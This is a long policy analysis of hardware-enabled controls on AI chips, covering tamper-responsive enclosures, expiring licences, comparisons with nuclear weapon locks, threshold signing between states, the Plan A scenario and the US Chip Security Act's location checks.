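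The signers could also reassure buyers by signing an update that permanently rules out certain future restrictions, such as slowing a chip below a certain speed. But if the code enforcing that guarantee had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

### The enclosure and the tamper response

A typical enclosure has a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills into it. The system can then erase its secret keys, or it can permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do that:

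- **Stored charge.** Capacitors release a surge that burns out vital circuits. Engineers could add these to existing chips.
- **One-way fuses.** The chip contains thousands or millions of fuses, and changing them makes it useless. The chip's designer would have to build them in.
- **Reactive material.** A thin layer on the chip's surface ignites and destroys it. This is the most experimental method.

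The sensors also have to work when the chip is unplugged, which normally requires a battery. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues note that the drawbacks of battery-backed sensing often discourage people from using it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* suggests making loss of power trigger the destruction, but then a dead battery would ruin an honest owner's chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring enclosures that need no battery. The device would derive its key from random physical irregularities in the enclosure, and opening it would change them and destroy the key. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

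Heat is a practical obstacle. The newest chips that Petrie and Aarne considered give off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let heat out without letting tools in. Putting a whole rack in one enclosure would be easier, but any repair would require opening it. If each chip had a 5 percent chance of needing repair in a year, a rack of 72 would have a 98 percent chance of needing at least one repair that year.

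Secure enclosures for small devices are an established product. *Tamper Resistance*, a textbook chapter, describes the IBM 4758, the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under the main American standard, and knew of no public break of any. But they thought a determined state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

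*Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, a post on the hardware engineer's blog bunniestudios, calls tamper resistance "a largely unsolved problem". It estimates that a laboratory with a few million dollars of equipment could probably extract a secret key from almost any chip that stores one permanently. Once the laboratory had studied a model, extracting the key from each further device would cost only about $10,000. High-end AI chips sell for more than that, so an enclosure that only protects a stored key may not be enough.

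### How far flexHEG has come

The 2024 memo on flexHEG predicted that a well-organized effort could demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The rating Ansari cited in April 2026 suggests that no complete system existed by then. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise states that full governance built into chips is "not yet available for most hardware".

Petrie and Aarne expected a serious project to cost between $10 million and $100 million. Their estimates for its parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, mostly for the guarantee processor and for software to record and check what chips compute. If the parts fitted existing chips easily, deployment could begin in two to four years. If manufacturers had to build flexHEG into new chips, those chips would take about four to eight years to replace older ones in leading AI development.

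Some of the technology for a chip lock may come from projects with other aims. MMEC (2026) describes GUARD, a project to develop a prototype secure graphics processor for defense and commercial use. GUARD is meant to protect the processor from outside interference, not to restrict its user, but it could produce enclosures or sensors that a chip lock would also need.

### The parts compared with a nuclear lock

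| Part | Nuclear lock | Chip lock |
|---|---|---|
| What opens it | A secret code of up to 12 digits | A licence signed with a secret key |
| Protection against guessing | Few tries in the better locks | A key too long to guess |
| Protection against bypass | A switch buried inside the weapon | Blocks spread across the chip, or an enclosure around it |
| Response to tampering | The weapon is useless until the factory rebuilds it | The chip loses its keys or never works again |
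| Normal use | Opens once, if ever | Renews for as long as the chip runs |

The signature on a chip licence serves as both an enabling code and an authorization code. Nobody gains much by intercepting a licence, because it works only once and on one chip. But anyone who stole the issuer's private key could unlock every chip that relied on it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage as group codes do for nuclear weapons.

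A nuclear lock needs a limit on tries because its code is short, but computers can handle much longer numbers. At a trillion tries a second, someone could try every 12-digit code in one second. Forging a common type of 256-bit signature at that rate would take about 10^19 years with the best known methods for ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could do it much faster, which is one reason Petrie wants some blocks to use other cryptography. A chip therefore doesn't need to disable itself after wrong entries, and designing it that way would be unwise because a saboteur could shut it down by sending bad licences.

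The buried switch and the scattered blocks are both designed so that removing the lock destroys what it protects. But an attacker can practise much more on chips, because a company can legally buy thousands and ruin a hundred of them, while a renegade government might have a few stolen bombs to experiment on. Unlocking one chip is also far less dangerous than unlocking one bomb, since a single chip is of little use for training a leading model. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so his lock could fail fairly often and still achieve that.

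Disabling a chip is also a more complete solution than disabling a bomb, which still contains nuclear material afterwards. A disabled chip with an erased memory contains nothing dangerous.

### Time, constant use and changing firmware

The owner of a stolen nuclear weapon can hope to recover it before someone defeats the lock. The seller of a chip usually cannot, because the buyer may keep it for years. The chip's rapid loss of value partly makes up for this. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that chips stop being useful for leading AI development about three to four years after the next generation appears. A chip lock that held until then would have served most of its purpose, whereas a stolen bomb could remain dangerous for decades.

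Chip locks would also have to work far more often. A million chips with weekly licences would need 52 million renewals a year, and a fault that affected one renewal in a million would stop about one chip a week.

Firmware makes a chip lock easier to repair. The United States took about 25 years to retire the last mechanical combination locks on its nuclear weapons, while a manufacturer could send new firmware to every cooperative owner within days. A dishonest employee or a thief with the manufacturer's signing key could also use a firmware update to remove the lock. Petrie's security blocks avoid this danger because their public key is part of the circuit, but for the same reason nobody could correct a mistake in them after manufacture.

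### Open and secret designs

The United States can keep its nuclear locks secret because it owns the weapons and does not have to convince anyone else that the locks are harmless. A foreign buyer of AI chips would worry, as Pakistan did, that an American device might contain a hidden switch.

FlexHEG's designers want to answer this by publishing the design. In Davidad's version, the authorities could stop certain computations, but only under rules the owner can see, and they could never use the system to read or alter the owner's data. The tamper response would be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

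A published design does not prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest opening and scanning randomly chosen chips to compare them with the plans. Another method is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority vote, so that one corrupt processor could not change a decision.

bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes a small security chip that puts part of this into practice. Much of its design is public, and bunniestudios explains how owners can use infrared imaging to check that it has no extra blocks of memory. This works because even the smallest block is large enough to show up in a simple scan. But the Baochip is far simpler than an AI chip, and its designer thinks it could take more than a decade before fully open chips of its general kind are commercially competitive.

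The enclosure's design is harder to make public. Petrie and Aarne note that manufacturers publish little about how their best enclosures detect tampering, probably because physical security still depends partly on secrecy. Experts believed that American nuclear locks met a stricter standard, under which even a thief with the drawings could not defeat the lock. If flexHEG enclosures cannot meet that standard, publishing their design would reassure buyers but also help attackers.

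The AI chip's design would probably stay secret too, since it is among the manufacturer's most valuable property. A guarantee processor that controlled all data entering the chip could block a hidden shutdown command if it recognized one, but it could not stop a sabotaged part inside the chip from failing on a set date.

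## Wrongful stops and failed stops: the always-never dilemma for AI chips

A chip lock can fail by halting work that the rules permit (a wrongful stop) or by letting forbidden work continue (a failed stop). A perfect lock would always stop forbidden work and never stop permitted work. Nuclear commanders faced the same pair of demands with the roles reversed, because a weapon is rarely used, while a chip is rarely stopped.

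This reversal changes which mistake people notice. A weapon lock that would not open when ordered might go undiscovered until a war, whereas a chip's owner knows within seconds if the lock stops permitted work. But if a chip lock could no longer stop the chip, the fault might go unnoticed for years because nobody had refused a licence. To test the lock, the issuer would have to withhold licences from some working chips, which would penalise owners who had done nothing wrong.

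Because forbidden work is rare, most stops may be mistakes. Ansari reports that software can recognize AI training in cooperative data centers with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. If a lock recognized forbidden jobs with the same accuracy in a data center that ran 10,000 jobs a month, ten of them forbidden, it would stop nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 500 permitted ones. Operators who saw about 50 false alarms for every real one would soon look for ways around the lock, as Feaver's paradox of control predicts.

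### Who pays for each mistake

An expiring licence makes a lock fail-closed, because the chip stops unless the licence is renewed. A lock that acts only on a stop order is fail-open. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, non-renewal is the only reliable remote off-switch because an unwilling owner can block a stop order. But any breakdown that prevents renewal also stops the chips of willing owners.

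| Event | Fail-closed lock | Fail-open lock |
|---|---|---|
| A storm cuts the data center's outside connection | Permitted work stops when the licences run out | Permitted work continues |
| The owner blocks messages from the issuer | Forbidden work stops when the licences run out | Forbidden work continues |
| The issuer loses its signing keys | Every chip eventually stops for good | Nobody can stop any chip |
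| Who bears most of the cost | Hospitals, firms and armed forces that use the chips | The other parties to an agreement |

Idle hardware is a small part of the harm from a wrongful stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000. Spread over four years, that is about $21 per chip per day. A hospital that relied on AI to read emergency scans could suffer far greater harm from an hour's stop.

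Proposals for international agreements give more attention to failed stops than to wrongful ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found kill switches in four and offline licences in three. They count a monitored facility as a success if it does not violate the agreement. By that standard, a system that switched off every chip would be a complete success. They do treat complete shutdown as the last resort, and they recognize that reliable checks would let permitted work continue, which would make governments more willing to join.

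*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that unplugging a whole data center could also stop important computing unrelated to AI. It therefore advises against putting such computing in the same building as AI computing, and suggests that operators could unplug only particular chips or servers.

### How long a refused chip keeps running

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, roughly the scale that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives for leading AI companies. Each chip has a 30-day licence, and the renewal dates are spread evenly over the month. If the issuer stops renewing the licences, the chips keep running for up to 30 days, with an average of 15 days and a total of 1.5 million chip-days. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, they perform about 5 × 10^25 operations after the refusal.

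These chips could still do about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Crossing that threshold brings extra duties but not a ban. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations, about one fiftieth of what these chips could still do.

The developer could not easily put all this work into one training run, because the cluster would shrink every day. With a cluster of constant size, the best plan would be to use the 50,000 chips with the latest expiry dates for 15 days. This would provide half the total, or 2.6 × 10^25 operations. A developer already partway through a run would need fewer operations.

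Shorter licences reduce this remaining work, but they make the chips more vulnerable to faults in the renewal system. The table shows what would happen if the issuer's servers failed for three days, assuming each chip needs a new licence as soon as its old one expires.

| Licence length | Total operations after a refusal | Largest run with a constant cluster | Chips stopped by the end of a three-day outage | Renewals per year |
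|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5.2 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 10,000 | 1.2 million |
| 7 days | 1.2 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 43,000 | 5.2 million |
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 100,000 | 37 million |

With 7-day licences, the total still slightly exceeds the EU threshold, but the largest steady run does not. However, the same outage stops more than four times as many chips as it would with 30-day licences.

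The right licence length also depends on a compute threshold that may change. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, note that the European Commission can update the EU threshold without full parliamentary approval, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 operations. Licences for the 100,000 chips could last up to 58 days if the total must stay below 10^26, about six days for 10^25, and 14 hours for 10^24.

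### What the designs say about reliability

Petrie recommends that licences last for days to allow time to restore a broken connection. If necessary, someone could send the licences by satellite or carry them to the data center on a storage device.

Restarts are harder to deal with, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence. If a storm cut off a data center's power and communications together, every chip would need a new licence when the power came back, even if the old one had weeks left. Spare licences stored on the chip could solve this in the firmware design, but they would not help with his scattered security blocks, because each block needs a licence for a random number it generates after the restart.

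Using thousands of blocks also multiplies the chances of a wrongful stop, because one faulty block may be enough to spoil an honest owner's results. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 percent chance, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 failures a year. Petrie expects that methods chipmakers already use for other circuits will reduce the risk.

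False tamper alarms would add up in the same way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even rare false alerts could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each of 10,000 chips had one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have one about every nine hours. Since the chips constantly exchange results, one stopped chip can delay the others. If the tamper response is permanent, the owner also loses the chip.

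An attacker who destroyed all the issuer's signing keys could permanently disable every chip. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each copy gives a thief another target.

The evidence on failed stops is not reassuring either. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and correcting a flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. No such locks are in service, so there is no operating record for estimating how often wrongful or failed stops would happen.

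### Grace periods, spares, slowdowns and release codes

A chip receives no licence whether its renewal is refused or a cable is cut. An allowance that keeps an honest owner's chips running through a ten-day breakdown therefore also gives a dishonest owner ten more days of use.

A seven-day grace period after a seven-day licence expires would fully protect owners against the three-day outage. But after a refusal, the chips would run for an average of 10.5 days and perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Renewing 14-day licences every week would have the same effect.

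Spare licences have a similar drawback. For his firmware design, Petrie suggested storing several on a chip to avoid interruptions, but recognized that owners might stockpile them. He proposed that the issuer demand proof that a chip had used its earlier licences before signing more. This limits the stockpile but cannot eliminate it, because a spare prevents interruptions only while it is unused. One spare 30-day licence per chip would triple the average time chips keep running after the issuer refuses new ones, from 15 to 45 days, enough for 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

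Slowing the chips is more promising because it hurts large training runs more than small urgent tasks. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a chip falls to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. At that speed, 100,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10^25 operations, compared with about two weeks at 20 percent. A hospital system that normally answered 10,000 requests an hour could still answer 100 at 1 percent, which might be enough for emergencies if staff had already decided which requests came first. But the system would be of little use if each answer took a hundred times as long and a doctor needed one within seconds.

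An emergency release code would let an owner restart chips without the issuer's help. If the hospital kept the code, it would in effect have a spare licence, just as a code in a British submarine's safe would give the crew everything needed to fire. The issuer could reduce the danger by limiting how many chips the code released and for how long. In three days, 1,000 chips can perform about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the EU threshold, while 100,000 chips would just exceed it. Using the code could also blow a fuse in each chip, so an inspector would later see that the owner had used it.

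A fail-closed system can also stop chips because governments disagree. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the first versions of a flexHEG's rules might last only a month, and all the chips could stop if the states that sign the rules failed to agree on a new version before the old one expired. The paper suggests letting one state, or a majority, extend the old rules. But if one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for a hidden data center.

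### Separating training from everyday use

Wrongful stops would do less harm if a lock could halt training while leaving everyday services running. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is meant to preserve current AI applications, so monitoring would start by checking whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. The coalition would develop on-chip mechanisms to check this, but inspectors would at first need continuing physical access.

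*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests treating research chips and deployment chips differently. If permission lapsed, a deployment chip in a critical system could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares to a "bill of rights". The rules might always allow any work on a small cluster with a slow outside connection, as well as particular tasks the authorities had approved as safe.

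The exception for small clusters would carry little risk. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and that many would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations and 50 years to perform 10^25. A hospital could therefore keep running a few chips of its own, but the exception would not help a hospital that rented AI services from a large data center.

Permanently approving particular models is riskier, because people may discover a model's dangers only after long use. The authorities also could not reliably force owners to install a correction if the basic rules contained a mistake. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes such rules as too difficult for early versions of the technology.

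Even running existing models can advance AI. Ansari lists using more computing power after training as a way around limits on training. A country with many chips could also run large numbers of AI research assistants to look for better algorithms. A lock that always allowed everyday use would permit both.

### Would armed forces exempt their own chips?

Armed forces have a strong reason to refuse a fail-closed lock. An enemy could disable their AI systems without going near the chips, by destroying the licence issuer or cutting its communications. Their own government could issue the licences instead and arrange backups. The lock would still protect against thieves, but it would give other countries no assurance.

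Secrecy is another obstacle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that the controls would have to cover military chips too, but warns that they might create new openings for spies. With Petrie's security blocks, each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per renewal, so 100,000 chips would send out about a gigabyte. Encrypted data also looks random, so guards at an isolated military data center could not easily tell whether someone was using the renewals to smuggle out secrets.

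Armed forces would therefore probably ask for an exemption. The US Navy, after all, operated its missile submarines without coded locks until the 1990s. But even a small exemption could undermine an agreement. If a country had 2 million chips and exempted 5 percent of them, the exempt chips could perform 10^25 operations in three days and more than 10^27 in a year. The country could exempt only about 800 chips if their yearly total had to stay below 10^25.

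*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a simple model to show how this could affect two rival states. Each state values keeping the agreement at 1, winning an unrestricted race at *W*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe at 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *D*, and if it doesn't, the first state to cheat wins with probability *P*. Cheating is therefore worth *W* × (1 − *D*) × *P*. In the paper's example, *W* is 1.5 and *D* is 0.1, so cheating is better than keeping the agreement only if *P* is above 0.74.

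If the rival could detect cheating quickly, *P* might be 0.6, and cheating would be worth 0.81. If exempt chips let a state build a secret lead, *P* might rise to 0.8, and cheating would be worth 1.08. Both states would presumably have exemptions, so each would also have reason to fear that the other had already started cheating.

Some researchers want to include military computing instead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for tamper-resistant safeguards and a system for monitoring the compute that participating countries use to develop military AI. It says these measures could support arms control agreements if research confirms that limiting compute reduces the risks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that isolated military data centers could release only brief, verifiable statements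 that they were following the rules. The paper expresses less confidence about chips in drones, because an army might replace them with unrestricted ones when war began.

A chip that only reports on its work cannot cause a wrongful stop. If an army stopped reporting in a crisis, its chips would keep running and its rivals would know something had changed. Such a chip is in effect a fail-open lock with an alarm, and armed forces might accept it more readily than an off-switch. The alarm protects the other parties only if they can respond in time. According to the paper, an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one based on locks, because the rivals' chips would be free to run and a cheater would gain less of a lead. But if the agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately turn all their chips to forbidden work.

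## Shared control of compute: dividing keys between states

An agreement based on reporting could collapse suddenly, but dividing the keys to the chips between states would make this harder. If chips accepted new rules only when several states had signed them, no government could by itself release its own chips from the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a state able to make chips could still leave gradually by producing unlocked ones, but the others would have time to react.

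### How a shared permit would work

Threshold authorization is a rule that a permit is valid only if a set number of key holders sign it. Suppose states A, B and C agree that any two of them can license a chip. Each creates a private key and guards it on its own territory. The factory builds the three matching public keys into the chip, along with the number two. A renewal then takes five steps:

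1. The chip generates a random number. Its owner sends the number to all three states and asks to run for another week.
2. Each state decides by its own procedure whether to agree.
3. A state that agrees signs a permit containing the random number and the week's allowance.
4. The owner collects the signatures and loads them onto the chip.
5. The chip checks that the number is the one it generated, that at least two signatures are valid, and that they match different public keys. If so, it adds the week to its allowance.

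In another version, each state holds a share of a single signing key, and any two shares produce one signature. The chip then needs only one public key, but it cannot tell which states signed. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to cooperate, mainly to protect against key theft. He leaves open whether the parties would be domestic regulators or countries in an agreement.

A simpler version could use a controller on a data center's power supply that shuts down the building unless both states have signed recently. Engineers could build this sooner than a locked chip, but the owner could rewire the building to bypass the controller, so the other state would want inspectors there.

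### Start keys and stop keys

A start key is required for work to begin, while a stop key is used only to halt it. Any NATO host that had a key had a start key. By withholding its key, Britain could keep a Thor missile on its launcher, but it could not recall one in flight. West Germany and Italy had no key to American bombs, although their pilots could refuse to take off. The closest thing to a stop key was Kennedy's order in October 1962 to disable the Jupiter missiles if anyone tried to fire them, which gave that power to American custodians rather than the hosts.

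A start key can give a state more control over a chip than over a missile, because a training run may last for months. If permits expire, a state can halt the run by refusing to sign new ones.

Ansari's list of unsolved problems in joint signing includes what to do when a signatory does not respond. If silence counts as refusal, each state has a start key, and a failed server in one capital could halt work in another. If silence counts as consent after 48 hours, each state has only a stop key and must object in time, perhaps while its communications are under attack.

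### The price of a spare signature

Suppose each key holder independently signs a legitimate permit 95 percent of the time. If two holders must sign, about 90 percent of legitimate permits (0.95 × 0.95) would get both signatures. A chip that needs a new permit every week would miss about five a year.

Adding a third holder and requiring any two signatures makes the system much more reliable. All three sign with probability 0.857, and exactly two sign with probability 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 0.135. The chance of getting at least two signatures is therefore about 99 percent, so the chip would miss a permit less than once every two years. The table also shows the risk of forged permits if each key has an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year.

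| Signatures needed | Legitimate permit succeeds | Thief can forge permits | Who can block a permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 90% | 0.01% | Either holder |
| 1 of 3 | 99.99% | 3% | All three together |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 0.03% | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | 86% | 0.0001% | Any one |

The drawback of two-of-three is that two holders can act against the third. A and B can license each other's chips and refuse to license C's, and C cannot retaliate because A and B don't need its signature. Under two-of-two, if one state refuses to license the other's chips, the other can at least refuse in return.

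The same problem arises when states vote on rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a majority could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses. If a rule needs *k* of *n* votes, a state can block it alone only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes. For example, if a rule needs five of seven votes, a state needs three to block it. The paper therefore expects major states to insist on a veto, which some governments also wanted in the Multilateral Force.

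### What the proposals would control

Belfield's paper and the flexHEG papers, all from 2025, describe several ways to divide control. The most ambitious recent plan is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It recommends a deal between the United States and China called Plan A.

| Proposal | What the keys would control | Who would sign or refuse |
|---|---|---|
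| Belfield | The start of large training runs | All parties must sign |
| *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* | Some development work, such as large training runs | Several states must sign |
| *International Security Applications*, shared rules | Updates to the rules on every chip | Every state or bloc in a small group must sign |
| *International Security Applications*, operating licences | Whether a chip may run | One signature from any of several major states is enough |
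| *International Security Applications*, mutual veto | Much of the other side's compute | Each bloc can refuse |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Work on chips in monitored data centers | The United States or China can halt it |

Joint approval of training runs would interfere least with everyday use, but the states would have to agree on which runs need it. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only three of eight proposals set a level of total training compute above which a run needs licensing or monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 operations, and the other two chose 10^25. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^22 operations in about four minutes and 10^25 in about three days.

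If a training run needs every state's signature, the most cautious state decides whether it goes ahead. The same requirement for new restrictions gives the decision to the state most willing to take risks.

Shared rules would also need protection against the secret extensions of old rules mentioned earlier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping each state's private key inside a tamper-proof device that numbers everything it signs. The device could then refuse to sign two conflicting versions.

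The operating licences in the table protect owners against a single hostile government, because a chip stops only if all the major states refuse to sign. But each of those states could always license its own chips, so the arrangement would restrain smaller countries and private owners much more than the states that held the keys. Ansari describes a stricter version in which all or most of the governments would have to approve.

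In the Plan A scenario, two countries would have power over each other's chips. They would first trace nearly all existing chips and move them to data centers that both could inspect, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the chips would eventually have cryptographic software that let either country halt their work at any time. If that software were not ready, the countries could use cruder kill switches.

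### A veto in a rival's hands

Under NATO's dual-key arrangements, the United States shared control of nuclear weapons with allies it protected. They disagreed about who should decide whether to use the weapons, but they all wanted them to work if the Soviet Union attacked. The United States and China would share AI keys as rivals, and each could gain if the other's chips sat idle. With its nuclear rivals, the United States went no further than offering to help with locks whose codes the owner would keep.

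*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that a lagging state will use its veto to pressure the leader to slow down or share technology, and presents this as the veto's purpose. It also describes a more dangerous use, in which a state that has secretly found a way around the lock refuses to sign updates, stopping its rivals' chips while its own keep running.

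A halt might also hurt one state more than the other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, describes a scenario in which China shuts down both countries' chips because its economy depends on them less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state would lose 10 units from a month's halt and the other would lose 4. The second state could threaten a halt unless it received a concession worth 6. The first would rather concede 6 than lose 10, and the second would gain more from the concession than it would lose from a month's halt.

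The critique also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. It mainly objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before someone uses the off-switch. In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other over whether to ban a new training method. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and welcomed proposals for a better one. For years NATO also had no official procedure for deciding on nuclear use, but its members had much less reason to exploit the lack of one.

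### Why rivals might still want a mutual stop

If one state's authorization had been missing in wartime, NATO could have been unable to fire its dual-key weapons while the Soviet Union kept firing. A halt that stops both rivals' AI chips leaves neither exposed to the other, so rivals may value the power to stop more than NATO allies did.

The previous section's model of two rivals suggests that a state's willingness to accept a mutual stop depends on its chance of winning the race. With the same figures, keeping an agreement is worth 1, while a state with an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe would expect 0.675 from racing. It should prefer shared keys even if unjustified vetoes destroyed 30 percent of the agreement's value, leaving 0.7. A state with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect more than 1 from racing, so it would refuse to share keys even if nobody ever misused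 a veto.

This fits Astral Codex Ten's argument that China might accept Plan A because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The critique of Plan A expresses doubt that Chinese leaders will believe they are losing. The scenario's author answered that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is a fair reply if both governments judge the race accurately, but if both are confident of winning, neither will want to share keys.

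A leading state would probably prefer to make a narrower promise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that such a state could guarantee not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, while keeping its lead in AI. The paper warns that a weaker state that accepted this might later be too far behind to negotiate better terms.

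Even a deal that both sides wanted at first might not last. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A cannot show why either state would keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also disputes the claim that the agreement would work without trust, because each side would still have to rely on inspectors, monitoring hardware and the other's initial declaration of its chips.

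Hidden chips are a particular problem for a mutual stop. Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If one state had hidden the rest, a halt would leave it with the only chips still running. Plan A calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so a halt would be fairly safe at first.

The danger would grow as both countries accumulated more chips and more software techniques that the agreement banned them from using. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a single secret project could eventually use them to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a week. The 30-day licences would then be much too long.

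### Diplomacy in late 2026

Current diplomacy is much more modest than these proposals. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

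Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The office of Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that month that he had separately proposed an international compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

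As reported, none of these commitments or proposals mentions chips, locks or other hardware. The incident channel resembles the American-Soviet agreement of 1971 on reporting nuclear accidents. The statements on human control are promises that no device enforces, like joint decision in Britain, and are much vaguer than the procedure Murphy and Dean wrote in 1958.

Shared keys would also go beyond the usual form of international cooperation on AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that off-switches and licences operate under domestic law, so an agreement would harmonize national controls rather than operate them. Ansari rates joint signing of training runs as speculative and reports that nobody has built a prototype. He also expects many states to reject a remote off-switch controlled by a single authority, and he found no detailed design for dividing that control. Even in Plan A's scenario,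 the deal does not become politically acceptable until 2028 or 2029, according to Astral Codex Ten.

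## Selling locked chips since 2025: who accepts them and who refuses

No company openly sells AI chips with an off-switch, so no buyer has yet had to accept or refuse one. But since 2025 Congress has been working on a law that would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are, and Nvidia has begun imposing a similar check on some foreign customers. Buyers' reactions to these checks, and to other American conditions on chip sales, are the best available evidence of whether they would accept a lock.

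### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China. Under the text that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a mechanism "that permits location verification" on every covered chip before export. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that chipmakers would have to report possible diversion. The department would also study further security methods, which could lead to stronger devices later.

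Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft for the mechanism: inspections of data centers, statements by companies, and location signals from the chip. With the first two, the Act would add visits and paperwork but no new hardware.

None of the reported provisions would stop or slow a chip or reveal who is using it, although Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. A separate Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 deals with remote use, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. The location requirement would not apply to chips already abroad unless someone exported or transferred them again.

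The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In July, senators prepared to add the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The Act was still not law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

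### What a location check can do

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that whatever signed it is within 150 kilometers. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometers away. The chip's holder could make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could make it seem closer only by extracting the signing key and answering from a machine near the server.

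Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell neighboring data centers apart.

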